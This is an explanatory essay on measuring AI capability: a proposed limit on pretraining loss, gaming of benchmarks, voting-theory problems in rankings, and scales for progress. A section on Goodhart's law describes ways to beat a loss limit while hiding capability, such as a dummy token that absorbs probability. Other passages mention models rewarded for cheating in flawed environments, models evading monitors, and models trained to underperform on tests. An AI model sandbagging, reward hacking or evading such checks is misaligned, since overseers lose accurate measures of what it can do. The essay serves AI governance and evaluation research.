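GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, but its index score is also clearly lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) also says that a limit would catch GPT-4.5 before o3.

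A similar pattern holds over a longer period. *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Yet from GPT-4 to GPT-5, METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from less than four minutes to more than three and a half hours. Someone tracking only loss would have concluded that OpenAI had made almost no progress.

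Defenders of a limit can reasonably reply that reinforcement learning builds on a pretrained model, so a cap on loss might restrict how far that later training can go. For example, GPT-4.5 with o3's later training might have been stronger than either model. How much a cap would help depends on how far further training can improve today's pretrained models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing models are already good enough for further training to turn them into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could probably help build smarter ones without anyone exceeding the limit. Larsen and colleagues, who work at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, conclude that a lasting slowdown would need more than a limit on perplexity.

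### When the measure becomes a limit

The usual worry about benchmarks is that a company will secretly train on the test text to lower its loss and impress people. A company under a limit would instead want a high loss and a good model, so it might try to make the model predict the test text badly without weakening it in any way that matters. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people have a reason to manipulate it.

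Kaplan thinks developers could do this very easily, for example by changing how they train. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a company building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite.

A less obvious trick would be to have the model assign 10% of its probability at every step to a meaningless token. This would multiply every other probability by 0.9 and raise the loss by −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, so a loss of 0.70 would become about 0.805. The company could then recover the original model exactly by deleting the token and rescaling the other probabilities. At the rate METR measured for 2026, this increase would hide about eight months of progress.

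Auditors with enough access could catch both tricks. Larsen and colleagues suggest that they read the training code, inspect the data, and give the model extra training to bring out abilities the company may have hidden. Auditors would have more difficulty when a company changes its tokeniser or trains its models to predict several tokens at once. Either change could affect the loss, but the company may have good reasons for it, so auditors would have to judge the company's intent. Davidmanheim still considers the perplexity of a pretrained model harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, though trivial to sabotage on a known text.

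Companies could also obey the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries that this stage carries more risk of teaching models to act against their developers' intentions. Developers train models in environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, and a flawed environment can reward a model for cheating. Anthropic has thousands of environments, and Kaplan cites evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a limit meant to allow time for better monitoring could increase the need for that monitoring. He describes the evidence for his argument as preliminary and circumstantial.

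Research would also continue during the pause. Companies could discover better pretraining methods without using them, building up what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If someone then stole the methods, or a company broke the agreement, capabilities could jump most of the way back to the old trend. Almost every way of slowing AI down creates some overhang, and they argue that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the damage from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

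Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: how capable models are after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. The second matters for Pachocki's milestone, which depends on monitors still working. All three are harder to measure than loss, and a company could manipulate them too, for example by training a model to underperform on tests. Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" leaves room for all three, so the two scientists disagree less than their headlines suggest.

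Larsen and colleagues considered the simplest version of the idea, in which companies train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They would support even that if a reasonable third party acted as referee, because a flawed standard can be amended and would still slow progress. They think the referee could fairly easily assemble a shared test text. But they prefer other ways of slowing down, and would like this one much better if it also restricted research into more efficient pretraining. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, rejects basing a slowdown on limits to models' capabilities. He would cap computing power instead, since companies would otherwise keep accumulating better algorithms.

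## When does "more capable than" have a definite answer?

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, but o3 scores higher on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Which is more capable depends on the measure. Tests in a single suite can also rank models differently, as an example with three invented models shows.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
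| A | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| C | 70 | 45 | 35 |

One system dominates another if it scores at least as high on every test in a suite and higher on at least one. A dominates C, so no choice of weights puts C ahead, and people who disagree about which test matters most can still agree that A did better than C.

Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A leads by 20 points on test 1 while B leads by 10 on test 2 and by 5 on test 3. B doesn't dominate C either, since C did better on test 1. Without further decisions, a suite provides only a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

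GPT-5 dominated GPT-4 on the ten-ability profile described earlier, but GPT-6.2 Astra did not dominate GPT-6 Astra on SecureBio's biology tests. Dominance becomes rarer as a suite grows. If two models had an even chance of winning each of k independent tests, the probability that one dominated the other would be 2 × (1/2)^k, or 25% for three tests and 0.4% for nine. Results on real tests are correlated, so the true probability is higher, but adding tests to make a suite fairer still tends to leave more pairs of models unranked.

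### Choosing the weights

To rank A against B, somebody has to decide how to combine the scores. Three reasonable methods disagree about which model leads:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 56.7 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| Geometric mean | 54.3 | 54.5 | 48.0 |
| Average weighted 1/4, 3/8, 3/8 | 53.8 | 54.4 | 47.5 |

The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so ratios matter instead of differences. A's score on test 1 is 1.33 times B's. B's scores on the other two tests are 1.2 and 1.125 times A's, which multiply to 1.35. Since 1.35 is slightly more than 1.33, B is narrowly ahead.

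With a weighted average, people can agree on which model leads without agreeing on exact weights, as long as they agree on a range of weights that all favour the same model. If tests 2 and 3 count equally, A leads whenever test 1 has more than 3/11 of the total weight, or about 27%, so someone who gives test 1 30% and someone who gives it 60% would both put A ahead.

A plain average is no more neutral than the other methods. MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 14,042 questions on 57 subjects. About 78% of the questions, and so about 78% of the weight in an average over all of them, fall outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) examined the results of 1,000 open models and found that the top 50 by overall score leaves out about 22% of the top 50 for STEM. Ability in STEM and non-STEM subjects is very closely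 correlated (0.965), but the rankings can still differ near the top, where people usually choose.

### Arrow's theorem

Evaluators can avoid weighing points on one test against points on another by using only each test's ranking. Test 1 ranks the models A, C, B, while tests 2 and 3 rank them B, A, C. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat tests as voters and models as candidates, which lets them apply results from voting theory.

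Majority rule ranks the models B, A, C, because B beats A on two of the three tests, A beats C on all three, and B beats C on two. But suppose C's developer trains it on questions like those in test 3, and its score on that test rises from 35 to 90. A still beats C on tests 1 and 2, and B still beats A on tests 2 and 3, but C now beats B on tests 1 and 3. Each model loses to one of the others by two tests to one, so none is best. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

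In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer voting rule can always escape such problems. In Zhang and Hardt's version, which needs at least three tests and three models, no method of turning the tests' rankings into one consistent ranking can meet all of these conditions:

1. It works for every possible pattern of rankings.
2. If every test puts X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
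3. No single test settles the order of every pair by itself.
4. The order of X and Y depends only on how the tests order X and Y, whichever other models are present.

The example is enough to prove Arrow's theorem for methods that treat all tests alike and all models alike. If such a method meets condition 4, then when X beats Y by two tests to one, it can rank X above Y, rank Y above X, or declare a tie. The first choice produces a cycle once C has scored 90. The second produces the same cycle in reverse. The third fails on the original scores, because A would tie with B and B with C, yet condition 2 requires A to rank above C. The full theorem also covers methods that treat tests or models unequally.

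Benchmark designers usually give up condition 4. HELM, a large suite for language models, ranks them by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. With only A and B in the original example, B wins two of the three comparisons and leads. Adding C produces a tie, with A and B each winning four of six. Adding a fourth model with scores of 65, 44 and 30 puts A ahead, with seven wins out of nine to B's six. A has moved from second place to first because two models that it dominates were added, although A's and B's own scores did not change.

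This also happens with real data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked models on accuracy, speed and length of output in HELM's version of MMLU. In world history, the ranking started with the 15 most accurate models that had complete results. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. The paper found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects, and majority cycles in 51 when it searched over sets of three measures.

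Those counts show that majority rule can produce an inconsistent ranking in most subjects, but it usually doesn't. Across all the combinations of models, measures and subjects that Gordienko and colleagues tried, majority rule gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. It did so every time with three accuracy measures, but only 81% of the time with one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures.

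A condition called single-peakedness guarantees a consistent majority ranking when the number of measures is odd. It holds if the models can be ordered so that, on each measure, scores fall as you move away from the top-scoring model in either direction. The original example meets this condition with the order B, A, C. After C's extra training, no order works, because each model comes last on one test and the middle model in a single-peaked order can never come last. Evaluators can check their own data for single-peakedness before they publish a ranking.

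Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that discard the scores. Averaging uses the scores, so it always gives a consistent ranking, and adding C cannot change the order of A and B. But averaging requires deciding whether 20 points on test 1 are worth more than 10 on test 2 and 5 on test 3, which is the judgement that rankings were meant to avoid.

### Diverse tests or a stable ranking

How much that judgement matters depends on how far the tests disagree. Zhang and Hardt measured this by making changes that should be irrelevant, such as replacing some of the correct answers in a test's key with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models but should not change their order on that test. If evaluators randomized more than a quarter of the answers in test 1's key, A's lead on that test would shrink from 20 points to less than 15, and B would overtake A on the plain average.

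Zhang and Hardt searched for the mixture of noise that disturbed each suite's ranking most. They measured each suite's diversity on a scale from 0, where all the tests rank the models identically, to 1, where the rankings look random. GLUE, a set of language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and noise could reverse 11% of the pairs of models. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed common sense, mathematics and science, had a diversity of 0.82, and noise could reverse 54%. Across the seven suites that average scores, the correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96. It was 0.61 across eleven suites that use win rates, where the irrelevant change was adding weaker models instead of noise.

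In these worst cases, the noise can leave as little as about 1% of a test's answers intact, which is close to deleting the test. But even with at least half of every answer key intact, noise could reverse 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

There is a trade-off between a suite's diversity and the stability of its ranking because noise can be treated as a change in the tests' weights, which alters the ranking only if the tests disagree. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that a suite is good, since copying one test a hundred times would make the ranking perfectly stable. A diverse suite covers more of what people mean by capability, and for that reason gives a less definite answer about which model is more capable.

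### Matching the conditions

Even dominance is weak evidence of greater capability unless the models were tested under comparable conditions. If A could search the web and C couldn't, A's higher scores might be due to the search engine. The conditions that have to match include elicitation, tools, computing budget, number of attempts, and prior exposure to the tests.

Matching elicitation can mean giving every model the same prompt, or spending the same effort on finding the best prompt for each. A shared prompt shows what users get when they treat the models alike, but it can favour a model whose training happened to suit that prompt. Equal effort comes closer to measuring capability, though effort is hard to standardise. Many comparisons do neither, because a developer tunes its own model carefully and runs competitors' models with default settings.

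Tools include everything a model interacts with during the test, such as the language model that plays the customer in some tests of AI agents. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes an experiment on retail tasks in which changing the simulated customer moved agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. That difference would be much larger than B's lead over A on test 3. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish the tools and settings alongside each answer, so that outsiders can check whether two results are comparable.

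Two models can be given equal budgets in tokens, money or time, but budgets that are equal in one unit are rarely equal in the others. If one model costs half as much per token as another, the same budget in dollars gives it twice as many tokens. The right unit depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company choosing a supplier probably wants to compare models at equal cost, while someone estimating what a well-funded attacker could do may not want a tight limit in any unit.

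Even when both models get the same number of attempts, that number can change which one scores higher. Suppose model X has a 40% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while model Y always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. With one attempt, Y leads by 50% to 40%. With five independent attempts, any one of which can succeed, X solves 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92% and Y still solves 50%. Both comparisons are fair, but the single attempt is a better guide for someone who can't check the answers, and five attempts are better for a hacker, who will know at once which attempt worked.

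Prior exposure is the hardest condition to match, because outsiders seldom know what was in a model's training data. The obvious case is contamination, where the training data included the test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe a subtler case that they don't regard as cheating. Developers increasingly train models on material that resembles the tasks in popular tests. This may improve a model for its users, but one family of models can then look superior to another merely because its developer did more of this training.

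*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) measures how well a ranking resists such training by the smallest number of tests a developer would have to train on to reach first place. In the example, C's developer would have to train on just one, because a score of 90 on test 3 would raise C's plain average from 50.0 to 68.3, well above A's.

### Training every model before the test

Evaluators usually can't remove a model's earlier preparation for a test, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed equalising it by training every model on the same task-relevant data before testing. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 in all, and checked whether the benchmarks' rankings of the models then agreed more closely.

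Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. When the models were equally prepared, the average τ over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If no models tie, this means that the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order rose from 76% to 88% on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so much of their earlier disagreement probably came from unequal preparation.

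Agreement among benchmarks doesn't prove that the rankings after extra training are right. The extra training might make every benchmark measure the same new thing, such as how readily a model learns from a little practice. To partly address this, Zhang and colleagues ranked models without instruction training by how well they predicted new text before the extra training. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterward (τ = 0.78), so the extra training seems to have revealed a difference that already existed. For models with instruction training, the agreement was only 0.51.

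The study has limits that matter for comparing leading systems. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and many companies don't let outsiders train their best models. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which training gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Leaving these out may have made the method look somewhat better than it is.

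The choice of training data can bring back the problem the method is meant to solve. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on the same test varied by over 16% depending on the source. Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. After training on that example, the model attempts each test question many times and is rewarded for matching its own most common answer.

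When Wang and Heckel prepared models this way, specially trained reasoning models lost most of their advantage over the model they were built from. That advantage had averaged 27 percentage points on one 7-billion-parameter model. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's reasoning and stayed ahead.

Whether train-before-test is the fairer comparison depends on what people will do with the models. It suits a company that plans to adapt a model to its own work, or someone worried that criminals will retrain a downloadable model. Scores measured without that extra training are more useful to someone who will use the model as it comes, since a model that could have learned the task but hasn't won't help them much.

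### Five theories of capability

Two evaluators can agree on the tests and the conditions and still draw different conclusions from the same answers. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every evaluation relies on a theory of what capability is, usually an unstated one. They describe five such theories, all taken from research on human test-takers.

| Theory | What capability is | How it explains a wrong answer |
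|---|---|---|
| Classical test theory | The average score a model would get over many equivalent tests | Random error |
| Item response theory | A hidden ability that makes correct answers more likely | The question was hard for that ability, or bad luck |
| Cognitive diagnostic models | A list of separate skills, each mastered or not | A missing skill, or a slip |
| Bayesian network skill models | A web of skills in which some depend on others | A missing skill, or a weakness in one it depends on |
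| Response time models | Speed as well as accuracy | Usually the same as item response theory, with speed measured alongside |

Most published benchmark scores are plain averages, so they rely on the first theory. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a version of the second, item response theory, under which models with equal accuracy can have different abilities. Suppose two questions have a difficulty of 0, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other 0.5. One model gets only the high-discrimination question right, and another gets only the low-discrimination question right. Both score 50%, but the abilities that best fit their answers are about 0.86 and −0.86, respectively.

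A cognitive diagnostic model needs a map from questions to skills. Working out 3 + 4 − 1, for example, requires addition and subtraction. The evaluator must also decide whether a question requires all its listed skills or whether any one of them is enough. Response times are less useful for AI than for people, because they depend on hardware and network delays. Jo and Wilson suggest that how much a model reasons, when the amount isn't fixed in advance, might be a useful substitute.

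All five theories treat leftover errors as random noise that averages out. Jo and Wilson think this is reasonable for people but false for current AI systems, whose answers can shift systematically with the wording of a question. In the simplest theory, they add a term for it:

observed score = true score + shift due to wording + random error

Adding more questions reduces the random error, but if one team wrote them all in the same style, it doesn't remove the resulting shift in scores, because the style affects each new question in a similar way.

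To see how large the shift is, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, such as finding rhymes, spotting sarcasm and judging whether an argument is valid. They gave each model 20 rephrasings of every question and compared the average score with the score on the original wording. The two scores differed by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction varied. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower on the original wording than on the rephrasings, while one Qwen and one Gemma model scored higher. On questions about causation, a smaller Qwen model scored above a larger one on the original wording but below it on the rephrasings.

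Changes in wording affected stronger models less. The scores of GPT-4.1 and its smaller version mostly changed by 0 to 8 points on a film-recommendation task and by somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. Both models are now old and the test was small, so the results are weak evidence of how much wording affects today's best systems.

Jo and Wilson then analysed the rephrased answers under four of the theories, leaving out response times. Averages and item response theory generally ranked the models in the same order, so the choice between them should matter little to anyone who only wants a ranking, but their estimates differed. One Qwen model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at deciding whether any word in a list belonged to a category, but its ability score under item response theory was lower for sarcasm because the category questions were harder.

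The two skill-based theories led to different conclusions about what the AI models lacked. The AI models did badly at recommending films. Under the diagnostic model, only low scores for social reasoning could explain this. The network model also included world knowledge, and in that model a lack of it explained much of the failure, so the scores for social reasoning were markedly higher. The answers don't show which diagnosis is right, because the difference came from the list of skills that the researchers drew up beforehand.

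One objection is that benchmarks are engineering tools, and a developer who needs a quick number to check whether last week's change helped would be slowed down by a theory. Another is that predicting success in real use matters more than measuring hidden skills. Jo and Wilson accept both uses, but reply that the number depends on assumptions whether or not anybody writes them down, and that these cause problems when someone reuses the number for another purpose. They propose publishing a short card with the results that states what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, which conditions the evaluators varied or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under another plausible theory. This seems like little extra work for a company that is already writing a system card of a hundred pages or more.

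### Equally hard for equally able systems

Comparing models from different developers requires one more assumption. A question may be harder for one kind of system than for another for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Measurement invariance is the property that rules this out. For two systems of equal ability,

P(correct | ability, kind 1) = P(correct | ability, kind 2)

for every question. *Position* (2025), a separate article that argues against giving AI systems human tests, calls invariance necessary for valid comparisons between populations.

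Whether a test item is unfair depends on what the test is meant to measure. Suppose test 1 presents its questions as scanned images, and models like B read scans poorly, which lowers B's score by 10 points. If the test is meant to measure only chemistry, B's score should have been 70, and its plain average would be 58.3, ahead of A's 56.7. If the test is meant to measure chemistry from scanned documents, B's score needs no correction and A keeps its lead.

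A test can be invariant even if different kinds of system get different scores on it, since one kind may really be better. Psychometricians tell a real difference from an unfair question by comparing test-takers of equal overall ability. If models from two families have the same overall score, but one family answers a particular question correctly 80% of the time and the other 40%, the question shows differential item functioning. Evaluators can then look for the cause and perhaps drop the question. To do this, they need the models' answers to individual questions as well as their total scores.

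*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) points out a weakness of matching on overall ability when a test is translated into several languages. Language affects a model's performance on the whole test, so it is unclear what "equal ability" means when one group took the test in English and the other in Swahili. If every question puts one group at the same disadvantage, the disadvantage shows up as lower overall ability and no single question stands out.

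As mentioned earlier, Claude models did better than predicted on coding and worse than predicted on images. This is some evidence that invariance fails between families of AI models.

A weaker form of invariance still allows some comparisons. Suppose a model's score is λ × ability + ν, where λ is the same for every family but ν, a bonus or handicap fixed within each family, differs between families. For two models from one family, ν cancels and the difference in scores is λ times the difference in ability. For models from two families, the difference also contains ν₁ − ν₂, which is unrelated to ability. A company can then use the test to track its own progress reliably within a family, but not to determine whether it is ahead of a rival.

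### A checklist for comparisons

The claim that one system is more capable than another has a definite answer if:

1. The people making it have said which capability they mean, which tests measure it and what a higher score represents.
2. Both systems took the tests with comparable elicitation, tools, computing budgets and numbers of attempts, chosen to suit the purpose of the comparison.
3. Neither system had better preparation for the tests, or the evaluators gave both the same training first.
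4. The questions are equally hard for equally able systems of both kinds.
5. One system dominates the other, or the people concerned have agreed on a way to combine the scores and on a range of weights that all favour the same system.
6. The order survives rewording the questions, and the gap is larger than the measurement error.

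## Can the distance between two levels be measured?

A comparison that meets all six conditions shows which of two systems is more capable, but not by how much. Measuring whether AI progress has sped up requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no current measure provides one. He starts from two charts. Epoch AI's capability index rises in a fairly straight line, which looks like steady progress, while METR's time horizons curve upward ever more steeply. Yet Ho and colleagues found that a simple formula roughly converts one into the other (R² = 0.85):

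horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Here C is capability on the original scale. The best models gained about 0.55 units of C a year, which multiplied the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 7.6 each year. The same progress therefore looks steady when plotted as C and explosive when plotted as the horizon.

### Two steps from a score to capability

Lewis divides the inference into two steps, from the score to what the test measures, and from that to what people care about. A stopwatch measures a footballer's running speed very well, so the first step is reliable, but the second fails because a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football. With a test of ball skills, the first step is doubtful too, because nobody knows whether each extra point reflects the same improvement in ball control.

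Scores can put models in the right order if, at both steps, more of one thing usually goes with more of the other. If better ball control usually brings a higher score and usually makes a better footballer, the higher scorer is probably the better footballer. But gaps in score are proportional to gaps in ability only if both relationships are very close to straight lines. Suppose three models score 40%, 50% and 60%, and the ability that matters grows tenfold with every ten points. Their abilities are then in the proportions 1, 10 and 100. The order is the same, but the second gap in ability is ten times the first.

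AI benchmarks rank models in fairly similar orders. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks. But even the order of two models can be unclear if the comparison doesn't specify how reliable they have to be. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a much shorter 50% horizon, about 2 hours 42 minutes, but a longer 80% horizon, 32 minutes.

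### Where an index gets its distances

Epoch AI's index uses a logistic curve to convert benchmark scores into distances. On a benchmark with a discrimination of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. The second improvement counts as twice as large because of the curve's shape, not because any test result shows it.

A different curve would give different distances. On a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the distance from 50% to 60% is the same as from 89% to 99%. On the logistic curve, the second distance is about six times the first. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues tried such a line and it fitted their data about as well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve).

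Data can sometimes show which curve fits better. Chess organisations switched from a bell-curve formula to a logistic one because weak players beat strong ones more often than the bell curve predicted. For AI, the results that could distinguish the curves would be those near 0% and 100%, which are very noisy.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, because the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' plain rank order. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, only shifted or stretched. When scores on new benchmarks rise quickly, the models may be improving faster, or the benchmarks may cover a narrower range of ability. The fit can separate these two explanations only because it assumes a common shape.

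Without that assumption, the index becomes something like a Mokken scale, which requires only that a more capable model should do at least as well on every test. Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, and each benchmark b has its own rising curve f_b. Now cube every capability and adjust each curve to match:

g_b(C³) = f_b(C)

Every predicted score is the same as before, but the capabilities are now 1, 8 and 27, so the gaps between them are 7 and 19 instead of 1 and 1. The scores determine only the order of the capabilities, so more results from the same benchmarks can't show which version is right.

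### The Rasch model

The opposite remedy is to assume more. The Rasch model gives every question the same discrimination, so that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(D − C))

and the odds of a correct answer are e^(C − D). One extra unit of ability multiplies those odds by about 2.7 on every question, easy or hard. Elo ratings work the same way. A player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of about 64% (counting a draw as half a win), whether the opponent is a beginner or a master.

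This gives the unit a meaning that a point on Epoch AI's index lacks. With the discriminations given earlier, a ten-point rise on the index multiplies the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI but by only about 2.2 on WeirdML. Under the Rasch model, the two factors would be equal.

Evaluators would need a large set of benchmarks with almost identical discrimination, which Lewis thinks would be hard to build. If they dropped the benchmarks that didn't fit, the good fit of the rest would be weak evidence for the model.

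Even if the first step succeeded, the second would remain, because the Rasch unit measures the odds of answering questions correctly, and those odds may not be proportional to anything else. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who can only detect differences of 50% will choose her only slightly more often than Bob. An Elo rating based on the first employer's job offers would put Alice far ahead of Bob, and one based on the second's would put them almost level, though she is 10% more productive in both cases.

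The psychologist Joel Michell argues that making each question more discriminating would eventually destroy the interval scale. If every model below a question's threshold failed and every model above it passed, the answers would show only the order of the models. Lewis's partial answer is that a success rate of 70% gives information about how far a model is above the threshold, whereas a question with a sharp threshold gives only a pass or a fail. But this works only if the variation comes from ability rather than noise.

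### Measuring capability in hours

Time horizons look more promising because hours have a true zero, so eight hours is twice four. Lewis tests whether capability could be proportional to the time horizon. He uses horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released ten weeks later. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute gain from that one version step would be larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5.

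Lewis admits that this may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and estimates of horizons that long are unreliable. On the 80% horizon, the step was only 40% as large as all the earlier progress. But better estimates wouldn't remove the problem, because whenever a quantity doubles, the last doubling adds as much as everything before it. Lewis calculates that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 30 times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

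Dividing every horizon by five, on the grounds that real work is messier than METR's tasks, doesn't help either, because it changes all the gaps in the same proportion.

On a logarithmic scale of the horizon, Opus 4.6 is about 1.3 doublings ahead of Opus 4.5, which is roughly six doublings ahead of GPT-4. A commenter on LessWrong proposed this scale, and its results sound more reasonable. Lewis replied that a logarithmic chart is easier to read but doesn't settle whether capability grows with the horizon or with its logarithm.

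He leans towards the logarithm himself, for a reason that concerns people rather than AI. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them:

time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

An adult who knows the times tables answers somewhat faster than a child who has to work them out. But the same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a mathematics PhD student can do in an afternoon. If difficulty and human time are related in this way, AI ability could rise at a constant rate while the horizon grew exponentially. In METR's data, which Epoch AI reproduces, the average score on the task suite rose from 41% to 75% between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, while the horizon rose from 9 to 289 minutes.

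Someone who pays for labour by the hour might still prefer the unlogged figure, since a system that can do twice as much work at a time could be worth twice as much. Lewis accepts this reading isn't crazy, but doubts that horizons closely match economic value; a system that can do eight-hour tasks can't necessarily do a day's work.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

This dispute matters because some of the best-known evidence about the pace of AI relies on distances between levels. In an analysis of 149 models, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that, which is 1.85 times as fast (90% interval: 1.3 to 3.1). Growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% around October 2024.

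In April 2026, Epoch AI checked four measures of AI capability for acceleration. It found strong evidence in three of them: its main index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a mathematics index. The best explanation was that reasoning models started from a higher level than ordinary models and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. By September, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models were gaining 14 points a year on its main index, compared with 6 for other models.

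A simple rescaling of the index removes this acceleration. The best score in April 2024 was about 127. If we leave the index unchanged up to 127 and divide every distance above that by 1.85, the models keep their ranking and the trend no longer bends. However, the curves of benchmarks that span 127 would then have a kink, which the logistic assumption rules out. The evidence for a speed-up in the index therefore depends on whether that assumption holds.

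Lewis's rival explanation is that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. From 2024, researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models were built for. On average, these benchmarks discriminate between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, or about twice as sharply without regularisation. The fit is supposed to allow for sharper tests. But if its measure of general capability gradually became a measure of reasoning, models improving mainly at reasoning would seem to be improving faster in general.

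METR's suite similarly joins two kinds of task. About a quarter are single short actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs with many steps. If a job takes ten steps, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate on the whole job from 35% to 60%. Steady progress would therefore look faster once models had mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones.

Consistent with this account, changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed surprisingly lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%. METR fits one curve to short and long tasks together, and without the short failures the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

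If Lewis is right, the three measures that accelerated don't corroborate one another, because all three shifted to reasoning tests at about the same time. The lack of a bend in WeirdML doesn't settle whether he is right. He would expect none in a single benchmark with low discrimination, but Epoch AI suggests another explanation. It thinks recent training may not have focused on anything like WeirdML, which gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

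Lewis calls his case "far from conclusive". The benchmarks may in fact have become sharper, which the fit would handle correctly. Older benchmarks may also look less sharp because most of the models tested on them score near the ceiling. He did not refit the index using only the older or only the newer benchmarks. A negative result would have been ambiguous, because a smaller dataset could hide a real speed-up.

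A better test would be to run old and new models on one fixed set of tasks that covers the whole range of difficulty and separates models about equally well at every level. The tasks should include subjects that developers have not targeted, because a speed-up in those subjects would be hard to attribute to a shift towards reasoning tests. A speed-up only in mathematics and programming would be real but narrow. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures concentrate on those two fields, where computers can easily check the answers. On present evidence, a speed-up in mathematics and programming seems likely, but a general one is unproven.

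### What a conventional unit can still do

Epoch AI argues that its scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, though other things people care about may not be linear in the index. But in Ho and colleagues' model, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may be twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though many people found the later jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump seem smaller, or that sparse data on older models distorted the fit. Lewis thinks the distances never measured impressiveness.

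Forecasting is a stronger defence, because anyone can check a forecast against its outcome if both use the same unit, even an arbitrary one. For December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's September trend gives a score of 168.8 for the next model to lead the index, with a 90% prediction interval of 165.2 to 175.0.

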